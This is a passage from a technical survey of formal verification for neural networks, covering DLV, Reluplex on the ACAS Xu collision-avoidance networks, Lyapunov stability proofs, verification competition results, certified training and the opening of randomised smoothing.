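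It is also hard to tell which pictures such a region contains. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so most combinations of 21,632 activations correspond to no picture. Changing a single pixel usually changes many activations, so a box that lets 40 activations vary and fixes the other 21,592 may contain very few pictures besides the original. The box is not equivalent to an ε-ball around the picture.

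The independence assumption can also cause the search to miss a label change. Suppose the right label leads by 1.5 − a − b, where a and b belong to different features, start at 0 and each range from −1 to 1. Changing either one alone leaves a lead of at least 0.5. Setting both to 1 makes the lead −0.5 and changes the label, but searching the two features separately misses this.

DLV's results suggest that such interactions are common. The bird house counterexample changed 6,346 activations, so it must have involved more than 1,200 features of five dimensions each. DLV found it because changes accumulate as the search moves from feature to feature. But even many search paths cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations. Huang and colleagues also cite the argument that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial examples. That argument is hard to reconcile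 with treating features as independent.

Without minimal steps, DLV can miss counterexamples even within a single feature, as the nine grid points in the two-input example show. Pixels have discrete brightness levels, so a search in steps of one level would be exhaustive. But five greyscale pixels with 256 levels each have about 10¹² combinations, and DLV checks only 243 points per feature. Hidden activations have no natural smallest step, and the span of 1 was a chosen setting.

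Liu and colleagues describe DLV as a layer-by-layer search for potential counterexamples, which seems a fair description of the image experiments. The counterexamples it found were real, but the reports of safety depended on unchecked assumptions. Huang and colleagues themselves concluded that verification was exponential in the number of features and had "prohibitive complexity for larger images".

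### Feature-guided games

The group's next tool did not use the network's hidden layers. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) extract features from the picture itself with SIFT, an older computer-vision method that finds distinctive spots without a neural network. They then treat the search as a game in which one player picks a feature and the other picks pixels in it to lighten or darken. The game continues from the changed picture.

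This avoids two of DLV's assumptions. Every pixel has some chance of being picked, so none is ruled out as irrelevant, and exploring the full game would cover every combination of features. But the full game tree has roughly 1000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ nodes for small images and 50000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, for ImageNet. Wicker and colleagues therefore used Monte Carlo tree search to explore a small part of it, which made the tool a fast way to find counterexamples. They tested it on the network that won a competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures. On average, changing fewer than five of the 37,632 input values changed the network's classification, and the search took 0.3 seconds per picture.

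### Replacing minimality with a Lipschitz constant

Wicker and colleagues also proposed a replacement for minimality. If a Lipschitz constant limits how fast the network's confidence can change, a fine enough grid cannot miss a change of label. Their condition assumed that every picture lies within half a step of a grid point. That is true for one pixel, but their theorem measures distance as the sum of the changes to all pixels, and by that measure a picture in the middle of a grid cell can be much further than half a step from the nearest grid point.

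*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) takes this into account. The label stays the same within a distance of g/L from a grid point, where g is the top class's lead at that point and L is that class's Lipschitz constant plus the largest one among its rivals. If this distance reaches the middle of the neighbouring cells for every grid point, checking the grid is enough.

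Suppose g is 0.5 and L is 10. Then each grid point covers inputs within a distance of 0.05. If distance means the largest change to any pixel, the grid can have a step of 0.1. For Euclidean distance on a 784-pixel image, the middle of a cell is √784/2 = 14 steps from its corners, so the step has to be about 0.0036. Even the coarser grid has 11⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁸¹⁶, points if every pixel can take any value from 0 to 1.

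Wu and colleagues used this to estimate the distance from a picture to the nearest counterexample. Their tool, DeepGame, raises a lower bound and lowers an upper bound as it explores the game. For one MNIST picture of a 4, the nearest counterexample it found was at a Euclidean distance of 2.84, but it could only rule out counterexamples within 0.012. With pixel values from 0 to 1, 0.012 is equivalent to changing a single pixel by about three of its 255 brightness steps. Each improvement to the lower bound took minutes at first and could take hours later. When Wu and colleagues let more features vary within the same budget, the gap between the bounds grew.

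DeepGame also found counterexamples faster than DLV and with fewer changed pixels. On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, it changed an average of 6 pixels and took 4 seconds, while DLV changed 13 and took 3 minutes. A related paper, *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018), computes lower and upper bounds on robustness over a whole test set, measuring distance by the number of changed pixels.

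### Full-range boxes over eight pixels

In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) instead chose a few pixels and let each take any value from black to white. Their tool, DeepGO, searches the resulting box of images for the lowest confidence the network assigns to the correct label.

When only one pixel varies, DeepGO evaluates the network at a few values of that pixel and draws lines down from each result with slope K, the Lipschitz constant. The network's true confidence cannot drop below these lines. For example, if the confidence is 1 at both ends of a range of width 1 and K is 4, the lines meet in the middle at −1. DeepGO then evaluates the network at the lowest meeting point, redraws the lines and repeats until the lower bound is close enough to the lowest confidence it has found.

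With several pixels, it nests these searches, searching over the second pixel for each value of the first, and so on. If each search needed ten evaluations, eight pixels would need 10⁸ evaluations. The number of evaluations doesn't depend directly on the number of neurons, so Ruan and colleagues could test networks with up to 19 layers.

One experiment used MNIST pictures shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with four groups of eight pixels selected by hand. For one picture of a 0, the network's confidence started at 99.95% and stayed at or above 74.36% however the eight pixels in a group were changed, so the label was safe for every setting of those pixels. None of the seven networks was safe on all the pictures and groups tested. Each region covered the full range of values for eight pixels and kept the other 188 fixed.

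The guarantee requires K to be at least the true Lipschitz constant. DeepGO can estimate K by multiplying the steepest slope between points it has already evaluated by a safety factor. Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimate becomes large enough as the number of points goes to infinity, but the search stops after finitely many. In the example above, the confidence is 1 at both ends, so the measured slope is zero and the estimate would miss any dip between them. A proof that uses an estimated K can therefore fail in the same way as DLV's search with non-minimal steps. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) estimates K the same way.

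## Aircraft collision avoidance and stable controllers: proofs over whole operating ranges

DLV and its successors had to make assumptions about the inputs between their grid points. Verifiers for networks with only a few inputs don't need such assumptions, even when each input has a wide range. The most studied of these networks are the ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and controllers that return a machine to a steady state.

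### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Neural networks that imitate the table need less than 3 megabytes.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied an early prototype made up of 45 networks. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

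The advice also depends on the previous advisory and on the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The developers trained a separate network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left, from 0 to 100 seconds, instead of making these two variables inputs.

Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks with continuous inputs.

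### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable, along with the equations and limits that the variables must satisfy. Some trial values violate their limits at first, and the algorithm repairs them one at a time by shifting other variables in the same equation. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable in its equation can shift to correct it, the constraints have no solution.

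Simplex cannot handle a ReLU because a ReLU is not linear. Katz and colleagues therefore gave each neuron two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. The second variable may temporarily differ from the ReLU of the first, just as simplex lets a variable temporarily fall outside its bounds. Reluplex fixes the mismatch by changing one of the two variables.

For example, suppose Reluplex is searching for an x between 0 and 1 for which the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and sets the first neuron's output to 0.5 to match. That neuron's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too. This makes x equal to 0.5 and the second neuron's input equal to −0.5, which its ReLU turns into 0. Every condition now holds, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting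 on either neuron.

If Reluplex has tried to repair the same neuron five times, it splits on that neuron, a strategy called lazy case-splitting. It also keeps tightening the limits on all variables, which fixes many neurons as active or inactive without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split on only about 10% of the neurons.

The Reluplex paper compares the tool with four SMT solvers and the commercial optimiser Gurobi on eight simple queries, each of which had a solution. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. None of the other tools solved more than three within four hours, and Gurobi timed out whenever it had to split cases.

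The method is sound and complete in theory, but the implementation used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 steps, the implementation measured the accumulated rounding error and, if it exceeded 10⁻⁶, recomputed its equations from the original ones. Katz and colleagues say this procedure increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

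### Results on ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. The table shows five of them, with the total time for each over all the networks on which Reluplex finished.

| Property | Region | Required advice | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder at least 55,948 feet away and flying at most 60 ft/s; own speed at least 1,145 ft/s; any angles | score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | proved for 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 110 hours |
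| 3 | intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching; both aircraft fast | anything but "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| 6 | intruder at least 12,000 feet away, more than 40° off the nose, on an almost exactly opposite heading; any speeds | "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
| 7 | all distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles and all speeds up to 1,200 ft/s | no strong turn | timeout on 1 network | – |
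| 8 | intruder behind and to the right, on a similar heading, at any distance; both aircraft fast | "clear of conflict" or weak left | counterexample for 1 network | 11 hours |

Checking property 3 took about 11 minutes per network, and checking property 1 took nearly three hours. Reluplex made 548,496 splits for property 6, far fewer than the 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns that 300 neurons could form in principle.

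The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

In a separate experiment, Katz and colleagues checked local robustness around five points, using one network and regions of different sizes. At one of these points, Reluplex needed 6 seconds for a hypercube that extended 0.01 in each direction, 1,331 seconds for one that extended 0.05, and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, for one that extended 0.1. The proof for the largest hypercube took about 2,400 times as long as the proof for the smallest, although its sides were only ten times longer.

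### Splitting the input box

Because the networks have only five inputs, a verifier can also split the input box, as branch and bound did with the unit square. The pieces are independent, so a graphics processor can compute bounds for thousands of them at once. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines the α-CROWN and β-CROWN methods, works this way on ACAS Xu. Zhou and colleagues report that it proved 138 property–network pairs in 281 seconds in total, using 7.2 million subproblems.

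The annual verification competition uses the same ten properties and applies the first four to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 instances. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools settled all 186 within the 116-second limit per instance, returning 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The settled instances include property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out.

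Some of the improvement since 2017 comes from faster hardware. But one of the three tools, nnenum, ran without a graphics processor, so better algorithms must account for much of it.

In the competition, SobolBox, a tool that samples the box and then refines the most extreme outputs, found 43 of the 47 counterexamples for these networks. It also reported 118 properties as true, but its positive answers are not proofs, and the judges penalised it for one wrong result.

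### Splitting along slanted planes

Cuts parallel to the axes can be a poor match for a ReLU network. In the two-input example from the first section, no finite number of them was enough to prove with intervals that the output is at most 2. Linear bounds fail too, because any square of side h in the corner at (1, 1) straddles the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where the second neuron switches, and the upper bound there is 2 + h/2. A single cut along the diagonal is enough to prove that the output is at most 2.

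Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, built DCut, a tool that makes such cuts. It picks an unstable neuron and takes the linear lower and upper bounds on its input. Where the lower bound is positive, the neuron must be on, and where the upper bound is negative, it must be off. These two conditions cut the region along slanted planes, with a third piece in between if the bounds differ.

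Bound propagation requires a box, but the pieces are no longer boxes. DCut therefore puts an extra linear layer in front of the network to switch to new coordinates, in which one axis is perpendicular to the cut. A linear program then finds the range of each new coordinate. The program involves only the input variables, so it stays small even when the network is large.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu. ReluVal, which Wang and colleagues built in 2018, halves one input range at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems on 93.5% of the instances. For one instance of property 3, it finished with 64 proved pieces, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. But DCut was faster on only 11.6% of the instances, because it solves linear programs, which takes much longer than halving a range.

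### What the properties leave unproved

Most of the ACAS Xu regions are wide along some inputs and very narrow along others. Property 6 allows any speeds and nearly any distance, but the intruder's heading may vary by only 0.005 radians, or about 0.3°. Property 1 allows every angle, but its limits on distance and speed restrict it to about 0.02% of the volume of the full operating range. Only property 7 covers the full range, and none of the other nine covers more than about 0.1% of it. Proving a property does not show whether the network is correct outside that property's region.

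The properties also concern a single piece of advice at a single moment. In a real encounter, the system gives advice repeatedly as the drone turns and the intruder moves, and it may switch to another of the 45 networks. A proof that the aircraft never collide would have to cover this whole loop and include a model of how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of a lookup-table controller, which had identified regions where collisions cannot occur.

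Property 3 illustrates the gap. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so an intruder 1,800 feet ahead arrives in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn changes the drone's heading by less than 3°. The proof rules out the advice "clear of conflict" here, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, any of the five advisories would probably come too late to help.

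Someone also has to decide whether the properties are the right ones. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 networks. The researchers then decided this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

### Lyapunov functions

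For some controllers, one can prove long-term stability by checking a single step from each state. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number, similar to an energy, to every state of the machine. V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and must fall along every trajectory.

For example, suppose a controller moves a cart from position x to 0.9x at every step, and let V = x². After one step, V is 0.81x², which is 19% less. If this holds wherever V is at most 2, we know without simulating the trajectory that a cart starting there will have V below 0.2 after 11 steps and will keep getting closer to the target.

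A sublevel set is the set of states where V is at most some number c. If V falls everywhere in the set except at the target, and the system cannot jump out of the box in which V was checked, then the system stays in the set and approaches the target. This proves that the sublevel set is part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system returns to the target. A system with a large region of attraction can recover from large disturbances.

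In machine learning, V and the controller are often both neural networks. To check the condition, researchers combine the controller, the equations of motion and V into one computation. Its input is the current state, and its outputs include V and the change in V. The verifier must then prove, for every state in a box, that either V is outside the range of interest, or V falls and the next state stays inside the box.

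Verifiers usually check this condition on a shell, the set of states where V lies between two values c₁ and c₂. One reason is that the condition is harder to prove near the target. In the cart example, V falls by 0.19 at x = 1 but by only 0.000019 at x = 0.01. Even slightly loose bounds are too imprecise to prove such a small decrease, so verifiers must leave out a small core around the target or treat it separately. Separate shells can also be checked independently and in parallel.

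Proving that V falls on one shell establishes less than proving it on the whole sublevel set. If the system moves continuously, it cannot jump across even a very thin shell, so the proof shows that trajectories starting inside never escape. Showing that they reach the target requires proving that V also falls throughout the interior. If the model advances in discrete steps, a step might carry the state across a thin shell, in which case the proof does not rule out escape.

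### Clip-and-Verify

The shell is curved but the verifier works with boxes, so it has to cut the large box into many pieces, until each one either lies outside the shell or is small enough for the bounds to prove that V falls. Zhou and colleagues designed Clip-and-Verify to reduce the number of pieces by reusing linear bounds that the verifier has already computed and would otherwise discard.

The two-input example shows how. On the unit square, linear bounds gave

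output ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5,

which can be as high as 2.5, so they failed to prove that the output is at most 2.2. However, the formula does prove this wherever 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ is at most 1.7. Any counterexample has to be in the corner beyond that line. The smallest box around this corner has x₁ between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 1, and covers 12% of the square. Computing linear bounds again on the smaller box gives at most 2.15, which completes the proof. Halving the two inputs in turn would have taken three cuts.

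Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. It needs only a simple formula for each input, so it adds very little time. They found that halving a box before clipping works better than clipping first, because both halves can use the line computed for the whole box and each can shrink differently.

Rounding the corner up to a box loses some information. Complete clipping keeps the line as an extra condition when it recomputes the limits on individual neurons. With one such condition, it can find the tightest limit exactly by sorting one number per input. If there are several, it adjusts for one at a time. The method took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, even though Zhou and colleagues stopped Gurobi after ten iterations.

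They tested both versions on a competition benchmark of 40 Lyapunov problems, then on harder tasks involving a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has a six-dimensional state. Verifiers had three days for each harder task.

| Method | Benchmark: subproblems | Benchmark: time | Drone: subproblems | Drone: time | Drone, larger region: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142 million | 115 s | – | over 3 days | over 3 days |
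| Relaxed clipping | 92 million | 99 s | 2.6 billion | 58 hours | over 3 days |
| Complete clipping | 5 million | 84 s | 1.1 billion | 22 hours | 29 hours |

On the benchmark, complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but cut the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. It helped much more on the drone tasks, where it was the only version to finish both. On ACAS Xu, relaxed clipping was slightly faster than complete clipping. It cut α,β-CROWN's total time from 281 to 151 seconds and proved one more property.

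The drone's box is far larger than the ε-balls in image benchmarks, with half-widths from 12 to 88.8 in the model's units. Zhou and colleagues took the tasks from a 2025 training method by Li and colleagues that expands the box during training, so the controller must learn to recover from increasingly distant states.

But the verified part of that box was much smaller. In the first drone task, Zhou and colleagues checked only the shell where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. If V is roughly quadratic, this shell makes up about 0.015% of the volume of the sublevel set it encloses. In the larger task, the shell where V is between 2.0 and 2.1 would make up about 14%. The verifier still had to search the whole box to locate each shell, which helps explain why a problem with six inputs needed more than a billion subproblems.

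### Small networks and whole state spaces

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard these problems are. The 2025 competition included a version of the Lyapunov benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, with just 275 parameters and six inputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. They list no results for other tools on this benchmark, so its difficulty for those tools is unclear. Four verifiers solved every instance of another benchmark, whose networks have only two inputs but between 17,000 and 67 million parameters. Many of the weights in those networks are zero, which may make them easier to verify than their size suggests.

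Another benchmark, cersyve, comes closest to covering whole operating ranges, because its input region is the entire bounded state space. Its control tasks have two to six state dimensions. Each network includes a safety certificate, a function that marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that every state marked safe respects the safety limits, and that the controller always leads from it to another state marked safe. Together, these conditions imply that a system that starts in a state marked safe stays safe forever.

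α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances of cersyve, proving six and finding counterexamples for six. NeuralSAT, the runner-up in the competition, proved four of the six true ones and PyRAT, which came third, proved two. All three found the six counterexamples. At least on this benchmark, finding failures was easier than proving that there were none, even with no more than six inputs.

All of these proofs depend on the model of how the machine moves. In LSNC-ReLU, a small ReLU network approximates the drone's equations of motion, so the verifier doesn't have to handle sines and cosines. The proof applies only to a drone that moves exactly as this network predicts. Extending it to a real drone would require a bound on the difference between the predicted and actual motion over the whole region, including the effects of wind and sensor errors.

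## Image classifiers: guarantees for small changes to every pixel

Proofs for image classifiers let thousands of inputs vary, usually by only a few brightness steps each, whereas the proofs for aircraft and drones let five or six inputs vary over wide ranges. Researchers have extended the image classifier proofs to much larger networks but have barely changed ε, the maximum change allowed to each pixel. The largest network in the annual verification competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

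Researchers obtain such guarantees by verifying a trained network, training a network to be easier to verify, or adding random noise to the image and proving a statistical statement about the network's answers.

### How α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds

α,β-CROWN has won the competition every year from 2021 to 2026. It starts from linear bound propagation and adds adjustable slopes, split conditions and cutting planes.

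Take the unit square again and let z = x₁ − x₂, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the correct class leads by

ReLU(z) − z/2.

The lead is half the absolute value of z, so it is never negative. To try to prove this, the verifier replaces the ReLU with its lower line αz, which gives a lead of at least (α − ½)z. If α is 0 or 1, this bound drops to −0.5 at one end of the range and the proof fails, but if α is ½, the bound is 0 everywhere and the proof succeeds. CROWN's rule of thumb always picks 0 or 1, whereas α-CROWN can find ½.

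Suppose the verifier keeps α at 0 or 1 and splits on the neuron instead. When the neuron is off, the ReLU outputs 0 and the lead is −z/2. If the verifier ignores the condition z ≤ 0, the lowest value is again −0.5, at z = 1, so the split hasn't improved the bound. β-CROWN adds a term βz, with β ≥ 0. Since z ≤ 0 in this case, the term can't raise the expression, so any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the lead. With β = ½ the sum is 0 everywhere, which completes this half of the proof.

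Cutting planes let the verifier reuse a result from one part of the search in the rest. Suppose it proves that no counterexample turns neurons 3 and 7 on together. Let s₃ and s₇ be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Every counterexample must then satisfy s₃ + s₇ ≤ 1, and the verifier can add this condition to all the remaining subproblems. With 20 unstable neurons, the condition rules out a quarter of the roughly one million on/off patterns. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that such conditions also tighten the bounds at the root of the search tree, so the verifier needs fewer levels of splitting.

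### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer. The best tool on a benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so all benchmarks count equally. The organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost. If two tools give different results, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it.

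At VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN won with 1,567 points on the 16 main benchmarks, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it won again with 2,344 points on 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck, a newcomer that developers at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,279, and PyRAT came third with 1,814.

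The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four image benchmarks. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively. VGG-16 is the ImageNet classifier on which DLV kept more than 99% of the searched layer fixed.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | 2025: proofs, counterexamples, unsolved | 2026: proofs, counterexamples, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
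| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100, 29, 71 | 127, 33, 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137, 38, 25 | 139, 38, 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17, 1, 0 | 18, 0, 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125, 0, 75 | 123, 0, 77 |

The number of counterexamples differs between the years, probably because the organisers drew new images, so a change of two or three instances means little. The improvement on CIFAR-100, from 129 solved instances to 160, is too large for new images alone to explain.

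VGG-16 has by far the most parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances. Some allow changes to a single pixel and others to the whole picture. Most of them can't be very hard, since nnenum solved 15 in 2025 without a graphics processor. The transformers are much smaller, with two or three layers, and the verifier only has to cover changes of up to 1/255, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their instances unsolved. Transformers multiply and divide values that depend on the input, and these operations are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

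The benchmarks' proposers removed many of the easy images, so these percentages don't measure the share of ordinary test images a verifier can handle. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total for CIFAR-100, to catch tools that wrongly report proofs. For the transformers, they removed images that a CROWN-like method could verify and images for which a thorough attack found a counterexample, which left borderline cases.

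The 2026 competition results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, show the effect. SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. On CIFAR-100, it found all 33 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but it proved no properties. It ran without a graphics processor, which must have made this result worse. On the CORA benchmark, which consists of smaller image classifiers, it solved 147 of 180 instances, only five fewer than α,β-CROWN.

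Filtering also makes it harder to catch mistakes. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. No other tool found a counterexample to any of them, so the judges had no grounds to penalize ACT. But ACT came tenth overall, solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its transformer proofs would need an independent check before anyone relied on them. Kaulen and colleagues describe a similar case from 2025. NNV reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, and a slightly more tolerant check of counterexamples showed that 19 were wrong.

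### Using several graphics processors

Verifiers run fastest when everything fits into the memory of one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested whether two methods for dividing a network between processors, both taken from the training of large models, would let verifiers handle larger networks.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the computation among processors. For a network with 262,144 hidden neurons, it cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to use interval bounds for some hidden neurons to avoid constant communication between the processors. The results remained sound but became useless, with the output bounds on a six-layer digit classifier moving by up to 792.

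The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer just before the verifier needs it, so the bounds are identical to those from a single processor. It reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks.

Neither figure applies to branch and bound, where the verifier stores a separate slope α for each unstable neuron in each subproblem. These slopes take up far more memory than the weights. For the digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between two processors slightly increased the memory each one needed, from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes. For the largest CIFAR-100 network, the weights took 95 megabytes and the slopes more than 4 gigabytes.

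Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes next. That would let the verifier process more subproblems at once, but it wouldn't reduce the number of subproblems, which grows with ε.

### Training networks to be provable

Whether a neuron is stable depends on its weights. If every pixel value may change by ε, the input to a neuron in the first layer can change by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … ),

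where the w's are its weights. The neuron is stable if its value at the original picture is at least this far from zero. Take a neuron that looks at a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours and has 27 weights of size 0.2, which add up to 5.4. At ε = 2/255 its input can move by 0.04, and at 8/255 by 0.17. If its value at the picture is 0.1, it is stable for the smaller ball and unstable for the larger one.

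Interval bounds repeat this multiplication in every layer. If each of seven layers made the intervals five times wider, a change of 2/255 in each pixel would produce output intervals extending more than 600 either side of their centres. Intervals that wide could not prove that one class scores higher than another.

Certified training changes a network's weights to make it easier to verify. At each training step, the program computes an interval for each class score over all allowed changes to the image's pixels. It then trains the network as if its actual outputs were the lowest score in the interval for the correct class and the highest score in the interval for every other class. Wide intervals increase the training loss, so training narrows them, which also leaves fewer neurons with inputs close enough to zero to be unstable.

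Training on interval bounds alone restricts the network severely, because it penalises errors in the bounds as well as real weaknesses in the network. A successor called MTL-IBP therefore trains on a weighted average of two penalties. The penalty from an adversarial example can be too low, because the example may not be the worst input in the ball, while the penalty from the interval bounds is too high. Their average can come close to the penalty for the true worst case. The resulting network is more accurate, but interval bounds are often too loose to verify it, so it needs a verifier such as α,β-CROWN after training.

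Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which they describe as state of the art. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that the label stays the same throughout the ball. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images, with no filtering.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
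|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get more than 95% of test images right, so even the networks for 2/255 are about ten percentage points less accurate. At 8/255 the gap is nearly 40 points.

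The rows for different ε are for different networks, each trained for its own ε, so they don't show how one network's certified accuracy changes with ε. A single network's certified accuracy can't rise as ε grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, and a proof for 8/255 therefore also covers 2/255.

Surprisingly, the verifier timed out less often on the larger balls. This may be because training for 8/255 has to suppress unstable neurons much more strongly, which lowers accuracy but makes verification easier. The timeouts matter more at 2/255, where they leave it unclear which network is more robust. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points below the standard network's, but if every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%.

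The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks took about 35 days of computing time. The 2026 competition included 60 instances from these networks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, and Vibecheck solved 33.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another way to make proofs easy is to build the network so that its outputs cannot change quickly as its input changes. The Euclidean distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. If no layer can increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Designers achieve this with weight matrices that rotate their inputs without stretching them, or by rescaling the matrices during training.

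The proof then takes a single run of the network. The certified radius is again the lead divided by the lead's Lipschitz constant, which here is at most √2. If the picture changes by a distance r, the list of class scores moves by at most r. The lead shrinks most when the top score falls by r/√2 and the other score rises by r/√2, so it shrinks by at most √2 r. A lead of 0.4 therefore gives a certified radius of 0.28. The calculation doesn't use branch and bound or have to handle unstable neurons, and it takes no longer for a large radius than for a small one.

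A designer can still set an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant in advance, because the earlier hardness results concern computing the constant for an arbitrary network. Bounding a finished network by multiplying its layers' limits rarely gives a useful guarantee. If each of ten ordinary layers can double a distance, the limit for the whole network is 1,024, and the certified radius shrinks accordingly.

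These networks are easy to verify because their scores can't change sharply between similar pictures, but this also makes them hard to train, since an accurate classifier would sometimes need sharp changes to separate similar pictures of different classes. To guarantee the label of a CIFAR-10 image against changes of 8/255 in every pixel value, this method needs a radius of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which requires a lead of 2.5.

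### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It turns a network into a smoothed classifier. To classify a picture, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer.

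Suppose the network answers "cat" for a share p of all noisy copies of a picture, where p is more than half. How far can that share fall if someone shifts the picture by a distance r in any direction?

The shift moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, so copies far along the direction of the shift become more likely and copies on the opposite side less likely. The share falls most if the network classifies copies as "cat" on the side that becomes less likely and as something else on the other side. The worst possible network therefore divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift.

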